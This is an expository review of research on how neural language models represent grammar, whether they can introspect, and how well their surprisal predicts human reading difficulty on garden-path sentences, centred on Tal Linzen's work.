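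They also measured the effect of changing the subject itself. When subject and verb were adjacent, this shifted the odds between the two verb forms by an average factor of 1,000 to 5,000, depending on model size. Larger models did not have consistently wider margins, even though they tend to choose the correct verb more often. GPT-2 also did better with plural subjects than singular ones, whereas Marvin and Linzen's LSTM had favored singular forms.

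The clearest result came two years later, in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*. Hao and Linzen (2023) edited BERT's encoding of subject number along eight directions at every word position in layer 8. Before the edit, BERT chose correctly between "is" and "are" 91.7% of the time. Afterwards, it chose incorrectly 84.6% of the time. They subtracted each component five times, which reversed its sign and made it four times its original size. Subtracting it twice would have reversed the sign without changing the size. Weaker settings produced the same pattern with smaller effects.

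Where the edit worked depended on the sentence. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" shows the number of the subject, and changing that vector alone in the early layers made BERT almost always wrong. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" also shows it, and changing the vector at "author" had no effect. By the last layers, the relevant information had moved to the position of the missing verb, and editing the vector there using new directions taken from that position cut accuracy to 7.6%.

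Hao and Linzen also checked that their edits weren't simply damaging the model. Editing words other than nouns and verbs along the number directions left BERT's predictions for those words intact, while editing them along eight random directions multiplied perplexity by 52.8. The results held in 25 other copies of BERT trained from different starting points. All the test sentences followed one template, so the word "determined" in the title is well supported for BERT's choice between "is" and "are" in such sentences, but less well supported for verbs in ordinary text.

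### Grammaticality and symbolic structure in newer models

Research has since moved to much larger models and more general properties. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, looked for a direction that separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones of every kind. They used a very simple probe, whose direction is the average vector of the grammatical sentences minus the average vector of the ungrammatical ones. They trained it on examples from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested it on 67 sets of English minimal pairs in each of 25 models.

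The probe succeeded on 13.4% of the sets in the smallest model, which has 14 million parameters, and on 94.0% in the best, which has 14 billion. When Li and Kim trained it on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, its accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model, so it wasn't just detecting improbable sentences. But a probe counted as successful if it beat one trained on shuffled labels by five points, which is a low bar. In five of the strongest models, successful probes averaged about 67% accuracy on English, where guessing gives 50%. Nobody has yet moved a sentence's internal representation across this boundary to see whether the model's behavior changes, so the finding doesn't show that the model uses the boundary.

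Some studies do intervene on current architectures. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Linzen, asked how a vector can record who did what to whom. Adding the vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" doesn't work, because "dogs chase cats" has the same sum. In the 1980s, Paul Smolensky proposed one solution, which gives each word a vector f and each role, such as subject or object, a vector r. Multiplying every number in a word's f by every number in its role's r produces a grid, and the grids for all the words are then added together.

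Suppose cats = (1, 2), dogs = (3, 1), subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, "cats chase dogs" gives a grid with rows (1, 3) and (2, 1), while "dogs chase cats" gives (3, 1) and (1, 2). The full formula stretches and shifts the result to fit the network's own vectors:

W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b.

The researchers fitted this formula to a network's vectors and then replaced the vectors with the formula's output. If the network still gives the right answers, the formula has captured the information needed for the task. They did this at all layers of GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and English. Two of the tasks were turning statements into questions and changing the tense of verbs, on which most of the networks in the 2020 study had followed linear rules. With the best choice of roles, accuracy stayed within 2.4 points of the unmodified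 model's on every task.

The formula also allows precise edits. Subtracting "polite" as a modifier of the object and adding it as a modifier of the subject should make the model treat "The economists stopped the polite tourists" as "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Moving adjectives worked 98% of the time, and moving relative clauses 96%. Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%. Edits that followed word order but not sentence structure mostly failed, which is good evidence that GPT-OSS uses structure in these tasks.

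In a separate experiment on seven models, however, roles based on word order fitted the vector at the full stop much better than roles based on syntax. That vector holds much of the information in the preceding sentence. The method also requires the researchers to propose the roles themselves, and a good fit doesn't prove that the network uses exactly those roles.

McCoy and colleagues favor an intermediate view, "limitivism", on which networks approach symbolic structure without fully reaching it. Their first piece of evidence, that the edits fail about a tenth of the time, is weak because an imperfect formula would also produce failures. Their second is better. They trained a small network to reconstruct sentences from GPT-OSS's full-stop vectors, and it got 71% exactly right. When they gave it the formula's versions of those vectors, which it had never seen in training, it got 96% right.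 The formula seems to have removed noise from a pattern that was already there.

They acknowledge that this leaves unexplained why networks often fail to use familiar words in unfamiliar roles. Najoung Kim and Linzen found in 2020 that networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. Networks may develop this kind of structure only for combinations that appear in their training data, but this is still a conjecture.

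### Whether models can report their internal states

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) dispute the evidence from three of several recent studies that concluded that language models can report on their own internal states. They argue that a convincing test of introspection has to meet two conditions. First, the report must depend on something in the internal states that the input alone doesn't reveal, which they call privileged access. Second, it must come from a representation about those states rather than from ordinary processing. For example, a model uses its internal states to label a review as positive, but that isn't introspection.

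In the first disputed study, Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) sorted sentences into two groups by their position along a direction inside a Llama model. The model learned from examples to predict the group for new sentences. But the direction came from a probe for ethical violations, such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried", so the model could succeed by judging only the behavior described. Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe. This still gave a definite direction inside the model, but one unrelated to ethics. Accuracy fell to roughly what the model would get by always naming the larger group.

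A similar problem affects a 2026 study by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which models predicted how strongly they held two conflicting beliefs, such as Paris or Rome as the capital of France. The models chose the correct one of three strength categories 42% to 54% of the time. A simple probe given only the initial vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 50% to 57%.

The third study, by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic (2025), is harder to dismiss. Lindsey added a vector for a concept to the internal states of Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected "thought". They sometimes did, with few false alarms. The input doesn't reveal the injection, so this meets the first condition. To test whether the models were detecting an injection or just something odd, Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection, in which the prompt insisted that the model was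 obsessed with something, such as olives.

Gemma-3-27B reported an injection on none of the trials where nothing had happened, 10.9% of those with a real injection, and 48.5% of those where only the prompt was odd. With only two answers available, "injected" may be the more sensible choice when the prompt contains a page about olives, so the version with a third answer, "prompt manipulation", is a fairer test. The models failed that version too. With one wording, Llama-3.1-70B answered "injection" on 40.2% of real injections and "prompt manipulation" on 37.6%.

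They couldn't run the test on Claude, because outsiders have no access to its internal states. Their result weakens the inference from Lindsey's experiment but doesn't show that Claude would fail. They conclude only that the evidence for introspection is insufficient. Even passing their test wouldn't show that a model introspects, because a crude detector of unusually large vectors could also pass.

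Others are more positive. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, found that models trained to predict their own behavior did so better than other models could. Singh and colleagues reply that a model might do this by working out its answer internally and reading off the property it was asked about, without representing its own processing. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning how they would behave. Part of the disagreement is over what "introspection" means. That paper defines it as reasoning about one's own policy, which is easier to satisfy than Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel's second condition.

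### Linzen on linguistics, meaning and reference

Linzen's papers on the implications of this work for language mostly address narrower questions than whether models understand it. In *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2019), a reply to the linguist Joe Pater, Linzen argued that linguists can specify the abilities a language system should have and design controlled experiments to test for them. In return, networks can help model how people process sentences and show whether a learner needs a particular innate constraint.

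Linzen and Marco Baroni discussed the second of these uses in *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2021), which reviews what networks learn about syntax and what this implies for linguistic theory. As with the experiments on yes/no questions, any conclusion about children depends on how the network's data compare with a child's.

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and Linzen argue that there is good reason to think a language model's words can refer to things in the world, even though a model trained on text has never seen a tree or met a person. They draw on the externalist tradition in philosophy, which holds that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. In Hilary Putnam's classic example, someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still refers to elms with the word "elm" because of the community the word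 comes from. Being able to refer to elms would not make a model an expert on them or show that it understands what it writes.

William Merrill, Zhaofeng Wu, Norihito Naka, Yoon Kim and Linzen tested a different part of meaning, entailment, in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024). One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. In an earlier paper, Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Linzen had argued that an ideal language model's probabilities should reveal entailment, assuming that speakers avoid redundancy. For example, someone who has written "I have two dogs" has little reason to add "I have a dog".

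The 2024 study found that a test of this kind could detect entailment in real models well above chance, though not perfectly. But the test worked in the opposite direction from what the theory predicted. The authors suggest that people write redundant things more often than the theory assumed, for example when explaining themselves. They take the result to show that models capture some aspects of meaning in order to predict text.

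### The objection from birds and airplanes

A more basic objection is that linguistic tests don't measure in models what they measure in people. In *Rethinking Linguistic Tests for Large Language Models*, Callegari and Simonsen (2026) distinguish competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of it. Linguists designed many of their tests to reveal human competence. Callegari and Simonsen argue that models, which learn language by other means, don't have competence in the human sense. Models and people can produce similar sentences through different processes, just as birds and airplanes fly by very different means. Callegari and Simonsen accept tests of performance as measures of what models do, but they reject inferring competence from a good score.

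Much of the work on agreement is unaffected by this objection, because the claim that a model prefers "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" is about performance. The objection applies when researchers go on to say that the model knows the rule.

The best reply to that has two parts. First, nobody observes human competence directly either. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue that people and networks should be judged by the same empirical standards. People do badly on sentences with several nested clauses, and linguists have attributed this to limited memory rather than missing knowledge. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that some network failures may not show missing knowledge either. If a pattern of judgments is evidence of knowledge in people, a critic has to explain why the same pattern isn't evidence of knowledge in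 a model, and answering that the model isn't human assumes the conclusion.

Second, interventions examine how a model produces its outputs. Callegari and Simonsen are right that two systems can produce the same sentences in different ways, which is why researchers edit a model's vectors. Birds and airplanes also both depend on lift, as studying their wings shows. When moving a relative clause inside GPT-OSS changes its answer as grammar predicts, that is evidence that the model's processing is sensitive to grammatical structure.

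It isn't evidence that people use the same process, so the objection still applies to anyone who treats a high score as proof that a model knows grammar the way a person does.

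## Comparing language models with human readers

To find out whether people and models process sentences in similar ways, Linzen's lab measures how long people take to read each word and checks whether a language model's probabilities predict those times. The link between the two is surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability in its context:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | context).

Surprisal is measured in bits, and each halving of a word's probability adds one bit. A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with probability 1/64 has a surprisal of 6 bits. According to surprisal theory, which John Hale proposed in 2001 and Roger Levy developed in 2008, the difficulty of reading a word is proportional to its surprisal. If readers slow down by 4 ms per bit, the 5-bit difference between these two words predicts that the second will take 20 ms longer to read.

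*An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (Yoshida, Isono and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two arguments for surprisal theory beyond the fact that people read expected words faster. Hale showed that, given a grammar, surprisal measures how much probability a new word eliminates. If the word rules out structures that together held 63/64 of the probability, its surprisal is 6 bits. Levy showed that surprisal also equals the size of the change in a reader's beliefs about the sentence's structure. In the strongest version of the theory, rare words, odd phrases and difficult grammar all slow readers down solely because their surprisal is high.

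Psychologists used to estimate a word's probability by asking people to fill in the next word of a sentence. Hardly anyone produces an unlikely word, so telling a probability of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000 this way would take an enormous number of participants. A language model assigns a probability to every word, and these probabilities predict reading times well in ordinary stories and news articles. But such texts contain few difficult sentences, which are where theories of reading disagree most.

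### Garden-path sentences

"The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion" is a garden-path sentence, one whose opening suggests a structure that a later word rules out. Most readers first assume that the hiker came across a dog. The word "was" doesn't fit that reading, so they have to switch to the one in which the hiker found that the dog was good company. Adding "that" after "found" removes the ambiguity, so researchers measure the garden-path effect as the extra time people spend on "was" when "that" is missing.

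Surprisal theory attributes the whole delay to the low probability of "was" after "The hiker found the dog". Older theories add a second stage, called reanalysis, in which a reader who has settled on the wrong structure has to repair it. Both predict a delay, so the test is whether surprisal predicts one of the right size. Van Schijndel and Linzen (2021), in *Single-Stage Prediction Models Do Not Explain the Magnitude of Syntactic Disambiguation Difficulty*, worked out how to do this:

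1. Have people read difficult sentences mixed with ordinary ones.
2. Using only the ordinary sentences, estimate how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds, after allowing for a word's length, frequency and position.
3. Multiply that rate by the difference in surprisal between the ambiguous and unambiguous versions of a difficult sentence.
4. Compare the result with the measured delay.

If surprisal is the only cause of difficulty, the rate from ordinary sentences should work for difficult ones too.

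In *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation difficulty*, Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024) used the method with 2,000 people and seven constructions. Participants pressed a key to reveal each word and read only four sentences of each kind so that they wouldn't get used to them. The surprisal figures came from Gulordava and colleagues' LSTM and the smallest GPT-2. The table gives the delay on the word after the critical one, where most effects were largest.

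| Sentence (critical word in capitals) | Measured delay | Measured ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|
| The girl fed the lamb REMAINED relatively calm | 202 ms | 31 |
| The girl found the lamb REMAINED relatively calm | 64 ms | 10 |
| Whenever the nurse calls, the doctors STOPS working | 57 ms | 7 |
| Janet charmed the executive of the assistants who DECIDES almost everything | 27 ms | 5 |

A fifth construction, as in "When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm", delayed readers by 150 ms. The other two produced no clear delay at that word.

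In *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026) simplify the arithmetic for the first row. Each bit of GPT-2 surprisal adds about 2 ms of reading time in ordinary sentences, and the ambiguity adds about 4 bits, so the predicted delay is about 8 ms. People actually took more than 300 ms longer over the critical word and the two after it.

The three constructions with "remained" delayed people by very different amounts, but the models predicted about the same delay for all three. A higher rate per bit would not fix this, because it would scale all three predictions by the same factor. *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty* (Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen, 2022) gave more weight to grammar, which made the predictions somewhat larger but still far below the measured delays.

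Some readers never fully corrected their initial misreading. After sentences like the one in the first row, participants answered the question "Did the girl feed the lamb?" correctly only 44% of the time. The agreement errors in the third row are also puzzling for any theory in which difficulty follows from probability. An ungrammatical verb should be extremely unlikely, yet it slowed readers much less than "remained" did in the first row. Huang and colleagues suggest that readers may have attributed the wrong verb to a typing error or their own faulty memory and moved on.

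### Reading forward and going back

People who reveal words one at a time can't look back, and a key press lumps together everything a reader does with a word. Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, therefore showed the 2024 sentences whole and tracked readers' eyes. They analyzed 368 readers and 409 sets of surprisal estimates, from models that included GPT-2, LSTMs and some with built-in memory limits. They used four measures:

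- forward reading time, or how long readers look at a word before moving on to the right;
- regressions, or how often their eyes jump back to an earlier word instead;
- regressive gaze duration, or how long they look at the word before jumping back;
- regressive go-past time, which adds the time they spend rereading until they get past the word.

The next table shows the average increase in the three classic garden-path constructions, beside the closest prediction from a model.

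| Measure | Critical word: people | Critical word: model | Next word: people | Next word: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward reading time | 17 ms | 12 ms | 16 ms | 12 ms |
| Regressions | 92% | 8% | 102% | 21% |
| Regressive go-past time | 313 ms | 29 ms | 584 ms | 29 ms |

Regressive gaze duration rose by 51 ms, while the predicted rise was 6 ms. So surprisal largely explains reading times when readers keep moving forward, but not how often they turn back or how long they then spend rereading. The agreement in the first row is approximate, because the true increase at the critical word could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 27 ms. One exception was sentences like "The suspect sent the file deserves further investigation", where forward reading time on the word after "deserves" rose by 33 ms, three times the prediction.

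Timkey, Huang and colleagues conclude that prediction and reanalysis both contribute to reading difficulty. Surprisal accounts for the routine work of recognizing a word and perhaps of fitting it into the sentence. Large slowdowns occur only occasionally, when the reader can't fit the word in and goes back.

### Whether the models had the wrong probabilities

Surprisal theory is about the reader's probabilities, which language models such as GPT-2 may estimate poorly. If so, a model with more human-like expectations could predict the full delay. Timkey and colleagues reply that the same probabilities worked well for forward reading, which would be odd if they were badly wrong, and that all 409 sets of estimates failed on rereading.

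They also calculated that, at a generous 12.4 ms per bit, the ambiguity would have to add about 34 bits of surprisal to reach even the low end of the measured go-past effect, 419 ms. The model with that rate assigned no word in the difficult sentences more than 25 bits. Even if the critical word had gone from 0 bits in the unambiguous version to 25 bits in the ambiguous one, the predicted effect would be only 310 ms.

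The failure also doesn't depend on assuming a linear relation between surprisal and reading time, because any function of surprisal alone would predict the same time for words with the same surprisal. The researchers matched garden-path words with words from ordinary sentences that had the same surprisal, between 12 and 15 bits. When readers looked back from the following word, they took an average of 802 ms to get past it in ordinary sentences and 1,840 ms in garden-path sentences.

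Yoshida and colleagues set out to build a better model than the existing ones. They trained GPT-2 further on the 2024 reading times, adjusting its probabilities until surprisal matched the delays. The adjusted models also predicted the delays in sentences with different ambiguous verbs. Models trained on one garden-path construction predicted delays in others, and the adjusted models predicted ordinary reading better than before. A language model's surprisal can therefore account for garden-path delays in key-press data.

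This result keeps surprisal theory viable but weakens part of its appeal, which was that reading difficulty was meant to follow from experience of language. Here the probabilities come partly from the reading times they are supposed to explain, and Yoshida and colleagues themselves ask what evidence could falsify the theory. They also fitted only key-press times, and eye-movement data are harder to accommodate because each word's single surprisal value has to account for every measure. Matching the rereading at the critical word would require raising surprisal enough to increase the predicted effect roughly elevenfold. At the rates from ordinary sentences, the same change would predict a forward delay of about 130 ms, but the measured delay is 17 ms.

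### Limiting the number of structures

Another possibility is that models are less surprised than people because they can keep more structures in mind at once. The probability of a word is an average over the structures s under consideration:

P(word) = Σ P(word | s) × P(s).

Suppose, using invented figures, that a reader gives 95% probability to the structure in which the hiker comes across a dog and 5% to the other. If "was" has a probability of 0.0001 under the first structure and 0.1 under the second, its overall probability is about 0.0051, a surprisal of 7.6 bits. For a reader who has dropped the second structure, its probability is 0.0001, a surprisal of 13.3 bits.

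Timkey, Dillon and Linzen tested this with recurrent neural network grammars, language models that build an explicit grammatical tree as they predict each word. They varied the number of trees the models kept, trying twelve settings from 1 to 1,000. Predicted garden-path effects were largest when the models kept between about 2 and 10 trees. With only one, the tree was usually so poor that the critical word was about equally surprising in both versions. This broadly agrees with *Algorithmic Consequences of Particle Filters for Sentence Processing* (2026), which proves mathematically that tracking only a few structures enlarges garden-path effects.

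The predicted delays still fell far short of people's, even when the researchers removed every tree with the correct structure and left the model with only incorrect ones. The shortfall therefore can't come from which structures the model keeps. The models give the critical word too much probability even under a structure that makes it ungrammatical. Reading times in ordinary sentences also fitted best when the models kept many trees, which is a problem because a fixed limit on memory should suit both kinds of sentence.

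### Why better predictors became worse models of readers

For some years, language models that were better at predicting the next word were generally also better at predicting human reading times, as Wilcox and colleagues (2020) found in *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models*. From about 2022, studies of larger Transformers found the reverse. Oh and Linzen (2026) argue in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that the newer models now predict words better than people do.

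The first difference is in long-term memory. After "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a large model predicts "Tupelo", but many readers never learned where he was born or have forgotten. Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion words, while an English-speaking child encounters at most 100 million by the age of 12. Models can also memorize a passage after seeing it only a few times. Analyses of reading times show that large models predict proper names much better than people do.

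Models and human readers also differ in short-term memory. A Transformer's access to earlier words doesn't fade with distance. When a passage repeats, models give the repeated words probabilities close to one. People reading it a second time speed up much less than they would if they remembered it word for word.

Oh and Linzen propose remedies for both:

- train on less text, and on text more like what people encounter;
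- remove facts that most readers don't know from a trained model;
- reward a model for predicting words close in meaning to the right one, so that other cities also get some probability after "born in the city of";
- make earlier words harder to retrieve, or return to recurrent networks, which have to compress what they have read into a fixed amount of memory.

They call the evidence so far preliminary because most of it comes from ordinary texts not designed to test memory. They want experimenters to ask readers what they already know, or to vary how much readers need to remember. Results on fading memory are mixed. Several studies found that favoring recent words improved the fit to reading times, but Abishek Thamma and Micha Heilbron reported in 2025 that a human-like fading memory helped Transformers learn language but made their reading-time predictions worse.

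The BabyLM Challenge is the most developed attempt at the first remedy. It is a yearly competition to train language models on no more than 100 million words, about 40% of them transcribed speech to children or text written for them. Linzen co-wrote the reports on its first two rounds. The limit puts a model's experience on the same scale as a child's. The entries have shown that models can learn a good deal of grammar from this much text, but Oh and Linzen say nobody yet knows whether the limit makes models' memory more like that of humans. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen got their main results from models trained on the BabyLM text, and those models underestimated the delays in reading garden-path sentences as badly as other models did.

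Limiting models' memory probably helps explain ordinary reading more than rereading. Oh and Linzen suggest that strong short-term memory may also explain why garden-path sentences are so easy for models. But the eye-movement study included models that forget earlier words at random, and they predicted rereading no better than the others.

### Agreement errors in people and models

Language models can also outperform people on subject-verb agreement. People sometimes accept "The keys on the table is rusty" because they mistake "table" for the subject. On Marvin and Linzen's test sentences, the LSTM made more agreement errors than people, but GPT-2 made fewer, at least with common verbs.

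Language models and people can also make different errors even when their error rates are similar. In 2018, Linzen and Brian Leonard compared recurrent networks with people and found that attractors caused errors in both. But relative clauses raised the networks' error rate and lowered people's, and only the networks made steadily more errors as attractors were added. In 2020, Suhas Arehalli and Linzen reported that language models captured some human attraction effects and missed others.

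Oh and Linzen attribute the low error rate of Transformers to their memory. A person looking for the subject of a verb can retrieve the wrong noun, while a Transformer can run many searches at once and is less prone to this kind of interference. In 2023 William Timkey and Linzen found that a language model with a deliberately limited memory captured human-like interference, which supports this explanation.

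### Making models forget

Differences in memory also matter when developers use a language model to stand in for a person, for example to test whether an AI tutor's explanations are clear. In *What human reading reveals about AI prediction capabilities*, the US National Science Foundation, which helped fund the eye-movement study, gives the example of instructions for putting up a shelf. If the model doesn't get confused where a person would, the developers will miss the problem.

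Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. People could repeat an average of 6.88 digits in order, while every model could repeat 20. Telling the models to imitate a participant in an experiment made no difference on this task, and reminding them that people have limited memories helped only a few. Examples of real participants' answers made GPT-5.4 more human-like on the same task but not on a different one.

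Actually restricting the models' memory worked better. The researchers gave each model four memory slots, roughly the number of items psychologists think people can hold in mind at once. The model read the material, wrote a note in each slot, and then had to answer from the notes alone. This raised similarity on the digit task by as much as 0.61, on a scale where 1 means that models and people have identical distributions of scores.

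Even then, the models didn't forget the way people do. People's errors come in runs, and after one wrong digit they also got the next one wrong 71% of the time. For models that had only been reminded of human limits, the figure was 56%, because they tended to repeat the whole list with a digit or two changed. For models with the four slots, it was 94%, because they often left out the end of the list.

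Wang and colleagues had 100 people read short invented biographies in easier and harder versions and answer questions about them from memory. They then tested whether a simulated reader could predict which of two texts people would remember better. The best model, Llama 3 8B with four slots, matched the human results about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The gains did not hold for every model.
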